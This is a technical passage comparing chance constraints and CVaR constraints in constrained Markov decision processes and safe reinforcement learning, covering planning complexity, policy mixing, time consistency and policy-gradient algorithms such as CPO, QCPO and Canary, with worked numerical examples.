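Some control researchers avoid this difficulty with a Gelbrich ball, which contains every distribution whose mean and covariance are close to reference values. *DiSKO* (2026), a method for steering nonlinear systems, enforces constraints required over a Wasserstein ball on a Gelbrich ball that contains it, because the worst-case CVaR then has a convex form. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also replaces chance constraints with worst-case CVaR constraints. A Gelbrich ball is a union of sets of distributions, each with a fixed mean and covariance, so for linear constraints the robust chance constraint and the robust CVaR constraint are equivalent.

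But the bounds in the second of these papers apply to one constraint at one time step. To keep the probability of any violation in a 100-step run below 5% without further assumptions, a designer could allow only 0.05% per step. The limit would then have to lie 44.7 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.36, although 3.3 would be enough for a normal distribution.

*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Nguyen, Lisser and Singh, 2022) studies decision processes with known transition probabilities and uncertain rewards. The objective is to maximise the level of expected discounted reward that a policy reaches with probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution in the ambiguity set. For a given set of rewards, the expected total is linear in the occupancy measure. When the means and covariances are known, the robust requirement therefore involves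 the same factor as the Cantelli constraint, √(1/ε − 1), and the problem becomes a second-order cone program, which is convex and which standard solvers handle well. If the true covariance could be four times the estimate, the factor doubles. With a Wasserstein ball as the ambiguity set, the problem is again mixed-integer.

The probability in this constraint reflects the designer's uncertainty about the rewards, since the expected total already averages over runs. Applied to costs, the method would limit the chance that a policy's mean cost is too high, not the share of its runs whose cost exceeds d. Like other methods based on the occupancy measure, it could not distinguish the spread-out policy from the all-or-nothing one. It also assumes the transition probabilities are known, so it offers no protection if they are wrong.

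## Which constraint is easier to plan for

When the model is known and the planner adds the unspent budget to the state, a chance constraint is usually easier to plan for than a CVaR constraint. Operations researchers, however, usually regard CVaR as the tractable constraint and the chance constraint as the hard one. Lu and Yi describe a similar view of decision processes, where chance constraints are reputed to break the linear structure that makes expected-cost problems easy.

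CVaR's reputation as the easier constraint comes from problems in which a decision changes the cost but not the probabilities. Suppose two portfolios each lose 100 in 4% of market states, but never in the same ones. An investor who holds half of each never loses more than 50. But if two policies each cost 100 in 4% of runs, choosing between them by coin toss at the start of each run still costs 100 in 4% of runs. Splitting money between portfolios averages their losses, whereas mixing policies averages their probability distributions, and CVaR behaves differently under the two kinds of averaging.

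### Mixing two policies

On the budget-augmented state, the violation probability is the expected value of a terminal cost that is 1 for any final deficit and 0 otherwise, so it is linear in the occupancy measure of that state. A chance constraint therefore becomes an expected-cost constraint on a larger state space, and solving a single expected-cost problem, for example by linear programming, gives the best policy.

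If the cut-off ν is fixed and used as the starting budget, CVaR also becomes an expected terminal cost, where the terminal cost is the final deficit divided by ε. But CVaR is the minimum over all cut-offs, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The CVaR of a mixture of policies is therefore at least the weighted average of their CVaRs, and often higher.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer illustrate this with two actions. In terms of costs, action a always costs 5, and action b costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. Suppose a policy chooses b with probability q. The probability of a cost above 5 is then 0.1q, which is a straight line. For CVaR at ε = 0.2, only the cut-offs 0, 5 and 10 matter, because VaR is always one of the possible costs. They give

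- ν = 0: 25 − 20q
- ν = 5: 5 + 2.5q
- ν = 10: 10

and CVaR is the smallest of these three values.

| Probability q of choosing b | P(C > 5) | CVaR at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 6.25 |
| 0.89 | 8.9% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 5 |

If the constraint is CVaR ≤ 5, the designer may always choose a or always choose b but may not mix them, so the only acceptable values of q are 0 and 1. Under a chance constraint with d = 5 and a tolerance of 5%, every q from 0 to 0.5 is acceptable, and if b earns more reward, the best choice is q = 0.5. The CVaR constraint therefore has the non-convex feasible set here, even though CVaR is well known as a convex approximation of the chance constraint.

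The set of policies that satisfy a CVaR constraint is a union of convex pieces, one for each cut-off ν. A planner can solve the expected-cost problem with ν fixed at each possible value up to d, then keep the best policy. In the example with d = 5, solving with ν = 5 finds only a, and solving with ν = 0 finds only b.

If costs are not discounted, the planning problems for different cut-offs ν share the same augmented state space and differ only in the starting budget. Chow and colleagues show that, for a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ, the penalised objective at ν depends on the value of the augmented problem when the budget starts at ν. One backward pass of dynamic programming computes these values for every starting budget, but the planner still has to repeat the pass for different values of λ.

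Another option is to treat ν as an unknown alongside the occupancy measure, which introduces products of unknowns. Carpin, Chow and Pavone (2016) arrive at a bilinear program of this kind in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*. They minimise the CVaR of the total cost of a robot mission whose length is not known in advance. To make the problem finite, they assume that every policy eventually ends the mission, and they stop runs that reach a time limit.

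Designers can mix policies to use up slack in a constraint. If one policy exceeds the cost limit in 2% of runs and a more rewarding one does so in 8%, choosing between them with a fair coin meets a 5% tolerance exactly. Mixing can also make a slack CVaR constraint tight, because CVaR changes continuously with the mixing weight. But the designer can't find the right weight by averaging the two CVaRs, and a mixture of two policies that both satisfy the constraint with slack may violate it. At d = 6, for example, a and b each have a CVaR of 5, but every mixture with q between 0.4 and 0.95 violates the constraint. The designer can certify a mixture of tested policies for a chance constraint by averaging their violation rates, but for a CVaR constraint has to pool the costs of individual runs and recalculate the CVaR.

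### One cost or several

Křetínský and Meggendorfer work out how hard these problems are when the payoff of a run is either determined by the state where it ends or a long-run average per step. The planner doesn't need to track a budget in the state in either case. With a single payoff, it can handle any combination of limits on the mean, VaR and CVaR in polynomial time. When the payoff depends on the final state, their linear program works with the probabilities of ending in each state and separates out the worst share of runs. The program needs a value for the VaR, which must be one of the final payoffs, so the planner can try them all.

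They also show when randomising is necessary. A deterministic policy without memory is enough to optimise the mean, VaR or CVaR alone, but meeting a mean target and a risk constraint together may require randomising. Suppose the mean cost must be at most 4 and the CVaR at most 8 at ε = 0.05. Action a fails because its mean is 5, and b fails because its CVaR is 10. Choosing b with probability 1/4 and a otherwise gives a mean of 4 and a CVaR of 7.5.

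With several kinds of cost, such as wear, noise and delay, planning under CVaR constraints becomes NP-hard, even when costs depend only on the final state. The proof uses the two-action example, where a CVaR constraint allows a or b but no mixture of them. Such a constraint works like a variable that must be true or false, and enough of them can encode a logic puzzle. If the number of constraints is fixed, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, but the planner has to guess a VaR for each constraint. With four constraints and ten possible values for each VaR, the planner may have to solve up to 10,000 linear programs.

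Chance constraints avoid this difficulty when costs depend on the final state. Each one limits the total probability of ending in certain states, so any number of them fit into one linear program. The comparison is less clear for long-run averages. In 2018, the best known algorithm for several VaR constraints took exponential time, but nobody had shown that the problem was NP-hard. Křetínský and Meggendorfer proved that the CVaR version is NP-hard and can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

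### How many budgets a planner has to track

When costs accumulate over a run, the main difficulty for both constraints is the size of the augmented state space. If the possible cost starts at 1 and doubles at each step, 30 steps can produce over a billion different totals.

This difficulty is unavoidable in general. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) studies the requirement that a run never exceeds its budget. When costs are non-negative, both constraints approach it as ε shrinks to 0. The paper shows that planning under this requirement includes, as a special case, the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, and taking it earns its value as reward and adds its weight to the cost. Planning is therefore NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness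 in the costs.

A positive tolerance ε does not make the chance-constrained version easier. If the items don't all fit, the best policy takes every item in a fraction ε of runs and packs the knapsack optimally in the rest, so the planner still has to solve the knapsack problem.

The hard cases arise only when costs have many digits. A collision count with at most one collision per step, for example, has only 101 possible totals over 100 steps. If costs are never negative, a CVaR constraint needs no more budget levels than a chance constraint. Once the budget has run out, each further unit of cost adds one unit to the deficit, so the planner can add a penalty of 1/ε for that unit immediately instead of recording the size of the deficit.

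The planner can round finer costs. Suppose a run has 100 steps, the limit d is 10, and the planner rounds each cost down to a multiple of 0.01. The rounded total is then at most 1 below the true total. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the true optimum, and it satisfies the chosen constraint with a limit of 11 instead of 10. McMahan and Zhu prove a guarantee of this type for their never-exceed constraint, with an arbitrarily small overrun, as long as individual costs are not too large.

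Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up. Every policy that passes the rounded test therefore satisfies the real chance constraint, but the test may reject other policies that also satisfy it. If a policy costs just under d in every run, rounding can change its calculated violation probability from 0 to 100%. Its CVaR can change by no more than the total rounding error, so CVaR is more stable to calculate on a grid. With discounting, Lu and Yi also have to cut off an infinite run after a finite number of steps. If γ = 0.99, each step costs at most 1, and the designer accepts an error of 0.1 in the total, their formula gives 691 steps.

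Some designers want a deterministic policy, for example so that a self-driving car does not change lanes at random. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient approximation method for limits on mean cost and for limits that no run may exceed. The method includes in the state the reward still to be earned, rather than the remaining cost budget, because rounding rewards cannot break the cost constraint.

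Chance constraints are outside its scope. McMahan notes that they are provably impossible to approximate efficiently in general, and that finding even one acceptable deterministic policy is NP-hard. Randomising would not help, because the violation probability of a mixture of policies is never lower than that of its best member. Lu and Yi's learning algorithm likewise assumes a planner for deterministic policies, and they do not claim that it runs in polynomial time.

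### Failure flags

These hardness results do not apply when a violation means leaving a safe set, because the planner then needs to track only whether the run has already failed, not a running total. Adding a flag for this doubles the number of states and makes minimising the probability of failure a standard planning problem.

A common alternative to the flag is to divide the tolerance among the steps, but this can be far too strict if the same runs are unsafe at many steps. The flag avoids this problem. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find an exact solution when there are finitely many states and actions. The paper also covers tasks in which a robot must reach a target without first entering an unsafe area. For these tasks, the flag has three values: in progress, succeeded and failed.

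The method solves two linear programs. It finds the best Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the penalty for failure, and then considers the policies that are optimal under that penalty. From these, it selects the policy with the best value of the original objective and the safest policy. Choosing between the two at random at the start of the run, with suitable probabilities, gives an optimal policy for the original problem.

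A mission with no fixed end has no final step at which to read the flag. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, solve this by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and nothing afterwards. The expected total of this cost is the probability of ever having a violation. They do not discount it, so a violation in the distant future still counts in full. They do discount the operating cost, so their state also records the current discount factor.

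Cordiano and colleagues prove that there is no gap between this problem and its Lagrangian version, and that their algorithm converges to a deterministic policy. The second result can't hold for every problem with finitely many actions. In the example with actions a and b, only an even mixture is optimal if b earns more and the tolerance for costs above 5 is 5%.

An exact planner also exploits weaknesses in its requirements. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulate a delivery robot that must reach its target safely in 60% of runs while using little energy. The standard optimal policy sometimes abandons the delivery because a failed run uses less energy. They propose minimising only the energy used in successful runs, since the battery use of a crashed drone, for example, is irrelevant. In 1,000 simulations, this reduced the average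 energy used in successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7.

The change removes the reward for failing on purpose, but it needs a larger state because the planner has to track the energy used as well as the flag. In the optimal solution, the objective also excludes successful runs whose energy use exceeds a certain threshold. It excludes the energy used in failed runs too, so it suits a crashed drone better than a failure that continues to cost money.

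### Policies that toss a coin in each state

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that an optimal policy needs to randomise between at most two actions in each state. Their constraint requires that, from every safe state, the system stays safe for the next T steps with a given probability. In each state, the planner chooses probabilities for the actions to maximise expected reward, subject to one linear inequality on safety. Because there is only one such inequality, there is always a solution that uses at most two actions, typically a safer one and a more rewarding one.

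The argument works because the constraint is linear in the action probabilities. It therefore also applies to CVaR at a fixed cut-off on the budget-augmented state, but not to CVaR itself, because the best cut-off can change with the mixture.

In practice, Shen and colleagues replace the chance constraint with a stricter limit on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps. They use an existing algorithm to train policies at several randomly chosen tolerances, then solve a small linear program to select two of the policies and the probability of using each. The mixture beats any individual policy if the best deterministic reward is a strictly convex function of the tolerance, so that each extra bit of tolerance adds more reward than the last. The same method could give badly wrong results for CVaR. A linear program that averaged the CVaRs of a and b at ε = 0.2 would predict a CVaR of 5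 for an even mixture, but the true value is 6.25.

### Planning with risk levels

Some planners track a tolerance instead of a budget. The run starts with tolerance ε, and at each step the planner assigns a tolerance to each possible next state so that their average, weighted by the states' probabilities, equals the current tolerance.

Suppose half of all runs reach state 1, where the agent chooses between a and b, and the other half reach state 2, where the cost is always 4. With a cost limit of d = 5 and an overall tolerance of ε = 0.05, the planner can give state 1 a tolerance of 10% and state 2 a tolerance of zero. The agent can then choose b in state 1, where it exceeds the limit in 10% of runs. The planner chooses how to divide the tolerance and which actions to take with the same objective, so the order of these choices doesn't matter and the method is exact for the chance constraint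 and for VaR.

For CVaR, the division describes where the worst ε share of runs comes from. It follows from the dual form, in which an imaginary adversary reweights the runs to make the mean cost as high as possible. In Godbout and Durand's notation, the risk level after each step is the previous level multiplied by the adversary's factor for that transition. The planner minimises the cost while the adversary maximises it, so the order of the two optimisations now matters. The correct calculation fixes a policy and then finds the worst division for it. The popular algorithm finds the best action for every possible risk level and then finds the worst division, which can give too low an answer.

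The same two states show the error at ε = 0.2.

- If the agent chooses a in state 1, half of all runs cost 5 and half cost 4. The worst 20% all cost 5, so CVaR is 5.
- If it chooses b, 5% of runs cost 10, 50% cost 4 and 45% cost 0. The worst 20% consist of the 5% that cost 10 and a further 15% that cost 4, so CVaR is 5.5.
- The algorithm finds that the worst division gives both states a risk level of 20%. At that level, state 1 has a CVaR of 5 with either action and state 2 has a CVaR of 4, so it reports the average, 4.5.

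No policy has a CVaR of 4.5. With d = 4.8, the algorithm would report that the constraint can be met when it can't. It may also return the wrong policy, because a and b tie at a risk level of 20%. Hau and colleagues prove that dividing the range of risk levels more finely may not correct such errors, and they report that many published claims that the algorithm is optimal are incorrect. Planning with a budget and a fixed cut-off avoids the problem, because the calculation no longer includes the adversary.

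### Plans that the designer later regrets

A way of assessing risk is time-consistent if judgements made at different points in a run agree. Neither constraint is time-consistent when the designer reapplies it to just the rest of the run.

In the example with two states, a plan to use b in state 1 satisfies the chance constraint with d = 5 and ε = 0.05, because only 5% of all runs exceed the limit. But once a run reaches state 1, the probability of exceeding the limit is 10%, so a designer who applied the same constraint there would switch to a. The same can happen with CVaR. If state 2 had a cost of 0 instead of 4, the plan's CVaR at ε = 0.2 would be 2.5 at the start and 5 in state 1, so with d = 4 the designer would approve the plan at the start and reject it in state 1.

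A designer who mixes policies can regret the outcome of the draw before the run begins. If the designer tosses a coin to choose between policies that fail in 2% and 8% of runs, the overall failure rate is 5%, but half the time the coin selects the 8% policy, which violates the chance constraint on its own.

CVaR can also err in the opposite direction. If the cost in state 2 is 4 again and d = 5, the plan to use b has a CVaR of 5.5 at the start, so the designer rejects it. Yet its CVaR is 5 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, so the designer would approve it from either state. A chance constraint can't produce this contradiction, because the violation probability at the start is the average of the later ones. A random move to state 1 or state 2 has the same effect as a coin toss between two policies, so the cause is again that CVaR is concave under mixtures.

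The designer can avoid reversals by carrying λ, ν and the remaining budget forward, so that the rest of an optimal plan remains optimal from every later state. Reversals can occur when a controller replans with a fresh tolerance, as in model predictive control, where it plans several steps ahead, takes one step and then plans again. Cordiano and colleagues point out that the violation probability of the actual run is then difficult to assess.

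Nested CVaR removes the inconsistency by changing the risk measure. It starts from the last step and works backwards, each time taking the CVaR of the current cost plus the risk calculated for the next state. Dynamic programming can then use the ordinary state, without tracking a budget or searching over cut-offs.

But a policy can satisfy a limit on nested CVaR and still violate both the chance constraint and the ordinary CVaR constraint. Take d = 5 and ε = 0.2, and suppose 15% of runs reach a state that always costs 5.1. The rest reach a state that costs 5.1 with probability 0.15 and otherwise costs nothing. The CVaRs of the two states are 5.1 and 3.8, so the nested CVaR is about 4.8, which is within the limit. The policy's ordinary CVaR is 5.1, however, and almost 28% of its runs exceed the limit.

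In long runs, nested CVaR can instead be far too strict. Suppose each of 100 independent steps costs 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. At ε = 0.05, the CVaR of the total is about 9.9, so the policy meets a limit of 10. But the CVaR of each step is 1, and nested CVaR adds these up to 100, the total if every step costs 1.

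## Changing a policy-gradient algorithm from one constraint to the other

Planning requires the transition probabilities. A designer who doesn't know them can instead sample runs, use the runs to estimate a gradient, and adjust the policy in small steps. Chow and colleagues built such an algorithm for the CVaR constraint and then adapted it to the chance constraint, so comparing the two versions shows what has to change.

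### The two sets of updates

In each iteration, the algorithm collects a batch of runs and updates the policy parameters θ, the cut-off ν and the Lagrange multiplier λ. For each run, let R be the total reward, C the total cost and S the sum of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps. Moving θ in the direction S makes the run more likely. In the table, means and shares are over the batch, each η is a step size, and the signs assume that the algorithm maximises reward.

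| Update | CVaR constraint | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|
| θ | add η_θ × mean of S × (R − λ(C − ν)₊/ε) | add η_θ × mean of S × (R − λ1{C ≥ d}) |
| ν | add η_ν × λ × (share of runs with C ≥ ν, divided by ε, minus 1) | none |
| λ | add η_λ × (ν + mean of (C − ν)₊/ε − d) | add η_λ × (share of runs with C ≥ d, minus ε) |

The two θ updates differ only in the weight that λ multiplies. The ν update raises the cut-off ν if more than a fraction ε of runs cost at least ν and lowers it if fewer do, so ν moves towards the VaR of the current policy. The chance constraint needs no such update because its cut-off, d, is given.

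The update for the cut-off ν includes a factor λ, so ν stops changing whenever λ reaches zero. An outdated ν is fairly harmless because CVaR is the minimum over all cut-offs. Apart from sampling error, a wrong cut-off can only make the constraint look tighter than it is.

A designer who switches constraints also has to recalibrate λ, because it is a penalty per unit of cost under CVaR and per unit of probability under the chance constraint. Updates to λ are also uneven under the chance constraint. At ε = 0.1, a batch in which every run violates the limit raises λ by 0.9 times the step size, but a batch with no violations lowers it by only 0.1 times the step size, so it takes nine batches without violations to reverse the increase.

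All step sizes shrink over time, at different rates. At iteration k they could be k^(−0.6) for ν, k^(−0.8) for θ and 1/k for λ. At iteration one million, ν's steps are about 16 times as large as θ's, and θ's are about 16 times as large as λ's. This lets ν track the VaR of a policy that hardly moves, while the policy adapts to an almost constant λ. Without ν, the algorithm has only two time scales.

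Chow and colleagues also give actor-critic versions, in which a second model, the critic, estimates the expected future cost from each budget-augmented state so that the policy can learn from individual steps. As in planning, switching from CVaR to the chance constraint changes the starting budget from ν to d. It also changes the final penalty from λ/ε times the deficit to a flat λ for any run that ends with no budget left.

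The CVaR critic is harder to train, because its starting budget changes whenever ν does. Unlike the chance-constrained version, the CVaR versions also need a procedure for updating ν. One updates it only at the end of each run, and another updates it at every step by comparing the critic's estimates for starting budgets slightly above and below ν.

### What each version learns from one batch

Suppose a batch has 20 runs, with d = 10 and ε = 0.1. The three highest run costs are 30, 11 and 8.

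| | Chance version | CVaR version with ν = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | violation rate 0.1 | CVaR 20.5 |
| Weight of the run that costs 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of the run that costs 11 | 1 | 30 |
| Weight of the run that costs 30 | 1 | 220 |
| Change in λ | none | up by 10.5 step sizes |

In the chance version, the constraint is exactly met, so λ does not change. If λ is positive, the update still makes the actions in both violating runs less likely, by the same amount for each. In the CVaR version, the constraint is badly violated, and the update penalises the run with a cost of 30 about seven times as heavily as the run with a cost of 11.

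The two versions therefore favour different policy changes. If a change reduced the cost of the milder overrun from 11 to 9.9, the violation rate would halve, but CVaR would fall only from 20.5 to 19.95. If it instead reduced the cost of the worse overrun from 30 to 12, CVaR would fall to 11.5 and the violation rate would stay the same. The chance version favours eliminating whichever overruns are easiest to eliminate, and these are often the mildest.

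The chance version also gets no learning signal from runs whose cost is just under the limit. Suppose the three highest costs in a later batch are 10.5, 9 and 6. The chance version gives the run that costs 10.5 a weight of 1 and the run that costs 9 a weight of 0. With ν = 6, the CVaR version gives them weights of 45 and 30, even though its CVaR estimate of 9.75 already meets the limit. If no run in a batch violates the limit, the chance version's penalty is zero, whether the highest cost is 9.9 or 0.

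The CVaR version penalises a near miss only if its cost is above the cut-off ν. In the original batch, the run that costs 8 has no weight because ν is also 8. The batch also doesn't fully determine the weights. Three of the 20 runs cost at least 8, so the update pushes ν up from 8, and it can then settle anywhere above 8 and up to 11. At ν = 11 the estimate is still 20.5, but the weights of the two worst runs are 0 and 190, so a run that breaks the limit gets no penalty. Larger batches usually reduce this ambiguity because they leave smaller gaps between neighbouring costs.

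Both versions multiply a run's weight by S, which includes every action taken, so in a damaging run they discourage the harmless actions along with the ones that caused the damage. This is a reason to use a critic.

### What the convergence theorems cover

Chow and colleagues state that, with probability 1, both policy-gradient versions converge to a locally optimal policy for their respective constraints. The assumptions are almost identical:

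- There are finitely many states and actions, and costs per step are bounded.
- No run can exceed some maximum length.
- The action probabilities change smoothly with θ.
- At least one policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare.
- The step sizes shrink at suitably different rates.

They prove the CVaR theorem in full and only sketch the proof for the chance constraint. The indicator 1{C ≥ d} is discontinuous, but the likelihood-ratio gradient doesn't require a smooth function. The chance-constrained proof is simpler because it omits the step showing that ν converges.

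The step it skips is a weak point of the CVaR proof, which relies on VaR changing smoothly with the policy. With finitely many states and bounded runs, C has only finitely many possible values, so VaR can change only in jumps. In the planning example, action a always costs 5, and action b costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise. At ε = 0.05, VaR jumps from 5 to 10 once the policy chooses b more than half the time.

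Both proofs also assume that the best policy changes smoothly with λ, which can fail too. Suppose b has a reward 1 higher than a, and at most 5% of runs may cost more than 5. In the penalised problem, b is the best choice when λ is below 10, and a is the best choice when λ is above 10. The best policy that meets the constraint mixes them equally, but at λ = 10 every mixture is equally good in the penalised problem. λ can therefore converge to 10 while the policy keeps switching between a and b.

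A common remedy for such swings is to return a policy chosen at random from those visited during training. This suits the chance constraint but is riskier for CVaR, because a mixture of policies can have a higher CVaR than any policy in it.

The actor-critic theorems need stronger assumptions. The critic's error has to vanish, which is hard to satisfy with the paper's linear critics and harder with a neural network. The CVaR theorem also assumes that the algorithm samples states according to their discounted frequencies, rather than in the order in which runs visit them. Chow and colleagues leave a proof for ordinary sampling to future work. Their chance-constrained theorem covers ordinary sampling because it doesn't discount costs, so an undiscounted CVaR version might well cover it too.

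Neither version is guaranteed to find a globally optimal policy. The policy-gradient versions also search only policies that depend on the ordinary state, while the best policy may also depend on the remaining budget. A designer can fix this by adding the remaining budget to the policy's inputs.

If λ gets stuck at its upper limit, the algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge to a policy that meets the constraint, so it doubles the limit and continues. Neither version guarantees safety during training. If λ starts too low, the algorithm has to break the constraint repeatedly before λ is high enough to have much effect.

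### Turning a quantile into a cost per step

Jung and colleagues enforce the chance constraint in its equivalent form, VaR ≤ d. Their algorithm, quantile-constrained policy optimisation (QCPO), builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that keeps policy updates small. PPO learns from individual steps, which is straightforward for an expected sum of costs. VaR isn't an expected sum, so QCPO adds an artificial cost c̃ to each step, chosen so that

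VaR ≈ E[ Σₜ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + c̃(sₜ, aₜ)) ].

To find c̃, QCPO gives each transition a weight w. The weight is high if the transition makes it more likely that the run's total cost will land exactly on the VaR. If q′ is the VaR of the remaining cost from the next state, then

c̃ = (w − 1)(c + γq′).

The derivation assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning the state and action fully determine the next state. One can then interpret the weights as a change to the policy's action probabilities. If the next state were partly random, the weights would also have to change the transition probabilities, which no policy can do.

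This assumption fails in some of the paper's tests, where a new goal appears at a random position each time the robot reaches the old one. The theory also requires C to have a continuous distribution, but the robot's costs are counts of contacts with obstacles, which are discrete. QCPO may still work well in such cases, but the theorems don't cover them.

The artificial cost depends on the policy, so QCPO approximates it with the previous policy's cost, which is reasonable if each update is small. The error bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Because w varies a lot in practice, the implementation also replaces it with a smoothed version between 0.5 and 1.5. Jung and colleagues prove that an update improves the penalised objective if the estimated gain, minus a penalty for changing the policy, exceeds the approximation error.

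The λ update avoids most of this because it uses the VaR of 100 complete runs. Errors in c̃ can still move the policy in a poor direction, but they don't distort the check on the constraint.

In the batch with costs of 8, 11 and 30, VaR is 8. QCPO's rule would lower λ by two step sizes, the chance version of Chow and colleagues would leave it unchanged, and the CVaR version would raise it by 10.5 step sizes. Unlike a violation rate, VaR shows how far the policy is from the limit in units of cost. But VaR would still be 8 if the worst run had a cost of 300, so QCPO does no more to discourage severe failures than any other method for the chance constraint.

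QCPO's critic predicts 25 quantiles of the cost, and the average of the top five estimates CVaR at ε = 0.2. CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all tolerances up to ε, so a designer could convert the artificial cost by averaging too. The converted method would still assume deterministic dynamics, and there is little reason to accept that assumption, because both the violation probability and CVaR at a fixed cut-off are already expected costs on the budget-augmented state.

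### Bounds on violations during training

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017 for limits on mean cost, does bound violations during training. It estimates the effects of an update from the old policy's runs and keeps the new policy within a trust region, a set of policies whose action probabilities are close to the old ones. If the update meets the estimated constraint, the new policy satisfies

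E[C] ≤ d + Kα, where K = √(2δ) γ/(1 − γ)².

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and α is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, caused by taking one action from the new policy and following the old policy afterwards.

The bound is usually too loose to be a useful guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, K is about 1,400. Even if α is only 0.1, a limit of 10 on the mean cost guarantees only that the mean cost stays below about 150. Reducing K to 1 would require a trust region about two million times smaller, which would slow training accordingly.

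To enforce a chance constraint with CPO, a designer can assign a cost of 1 when a run exceeds d and limit the expected cost to ε. Tangri and Calliess use this version as a baseline. The conversion is exact only without discounting, but K is then infinite. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as only 0.37. The designer could cancel the discount by assigning larger costs to later violations, but the cost would have to be 2.7 at step 100 and about 23,000 at step 1,000, which would make α larger.

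The same argument works for CVaR if the designer holds ν fixed during each update. The quantity ν + E[(C − ν)₊]/ε is then an expected cost plus a constant and is never below CVaR, so an upper bound on it also bounds CVaR. However, dividing by ε tends to increase α and loosen the bound.

Several algorithms already combine a CVaR constraint with modern training methods. Tangri and Calliess describe CVaR-CPO as a trust-region method whose critic predicts the whole distribution of costs. That distribution also gives the violation probability, so the critic should still be usable with a chance constraint. CPPO adds a CVaR constraint to PPO through a Lagrange multiplier λ. Like the algorithms of Chow and colleagues, it relies on λ to bring the policy back within the constraint after a violation.

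According to Jung and colleagues, WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) estimates only the mean and variance of the cost and calculates CVaR as if the cost were normally distributed. At ε = 0.1, CVaR is then the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. A designer could switch to a chance constraint by changing 1.75 to 1.28.

That would be the easiest conversion, but it is only as accurate as the normal approximation. Suppose the other 17 runs in the batch each have a cost of 4, so that the mean is 5.85 and the standard deviation is 5.80. The normal formulas give a VaR of 13.3 and a CVaR of 16.0, while the batch's actual VaR is 8 and its actual CVaR is 20.5. The approximation makes the chance constraint appear violated when it is satisfied, and it understates CVaR.

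### The Cantelli method

Canary, the 2026 method of Tangri and Calliess, also uses only the mean μ and variance σ² but doesn't assume a normal distribution. It extends CPO to the Cantelli constraint, which requires μ ≤ d and

B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (d − μ)² ≤ 0.

Because this constraint implies both of the others, Canary needs no conversion between them.

CPO requires costs that add up over the steps of a run, but C², the square of the run's total cost, isn't directly a sum of per-step costs. Tangri and Calliess therefore include y, the cost so far, in the state. Without discounting, a step that costs c raises C² by c² + 2yc, which CPO can use as that step's cost. Steps that cost 3, 4 and 4 raise C² by 9, 40 and 72, which add up to 121, the square of 11. The second 4 adds more than the first because y has grown from 3 to 7. Every step with a cost raises C², so the policy receives feedback well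 before the budget runs out.

The variance also contains μ², which no per-step cost can represent because it is the square of an average over runs. Canary estimates the new policy's mean as CPO does and squares the estimate.

Theorem 4.1 then bounds how far an update can overshoot. If the update meets the estimated constraints, the new policy satisfies μ ≤ d + Kα and

B ≤ K [ (1/ε − 1)α̃ + 2|d|α + (2α/ε)(|μ_old| + α/(1 − γ)) ],

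where μ_old is the old policy's mean cost, α̃ is the counterpart of α for the squared cost, and K is the same factor as in CPO. This is a real extension of CPO's guarantee from the mean to the tail, but it inherits the large factor K and adds terms that grow as ε shrinks. It also ignores errors in estimating the costs, as CPO's bound does. Tangri and Calliess ran their experiments without discounting, in which case K is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

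Nor does the theorem directly limit the violation probability. If B is at most b and the mean is below d, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(C > d) ≤ ε/(1 − εb/σ²),

provided that b is less than (1/ε − 1)σ². At ε = 0.1, an overshoot of b = 5σ² therefore allows violations in up to 20% of runs. If the variance is small, even a small overshoot can leave the violation probability unbounded.

When no policy in the trust region meets the estimated constraints, Canary tries to recover. If it can't bring the mean within d, it reduces the mean as far as possible. Otherwise it keeps the mean within d and minimises B. Tangri and Calliess state that none of these updates guarantees that the chance constraint is met. They prove that, for normal updates and the update that minimises B, if the standard deviation is large enough, the mean won't be so high that a violation of the chance constraint is certain.

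Canary's gradient also differs from the other two. Up to a constant that doesn't affect the expected gradient, a run's weight is

(1/ε − 1)C² + 2(d − μ/ε)C.

In the batch where 17 runs have a cost of 4, this is 9C² − 97C. The table shows the weights relative to those of a run with cost 4, and includes a hypothetical run with cost 0.

| Cost of the run | Chance | CVaR, ν = 8 | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
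| 0 | 0 | 0 | 244 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| 11 | 1 | 30 | 266 |
| 30 | 1 | 220 | 5,434 |

The Cantelli weights respond to the near miss at 8 and penalise the run with cost 30 about 20 times as heavily as the run with cost 11. But they also penalise a run with zero cost almost as heavily as the violation at 11, because unusually low costs increase the variance.

A constraint on the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation can reject an improvement. At ε = 0.1, the mean plus three standard deviations has to be at most 10. A policy with a cost of 9.9 in every run passes. If the cost dropped to zero in a tenth of the runs, the mean would fall to 8.91, but the standard deviation would rise from 0 to 2.97 and the policy would fail. If a policy satisfies the chance constraint or the CVaR constraint, lowering its cost in some runs can't make it fail that constraint.

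### CVaR of single steps

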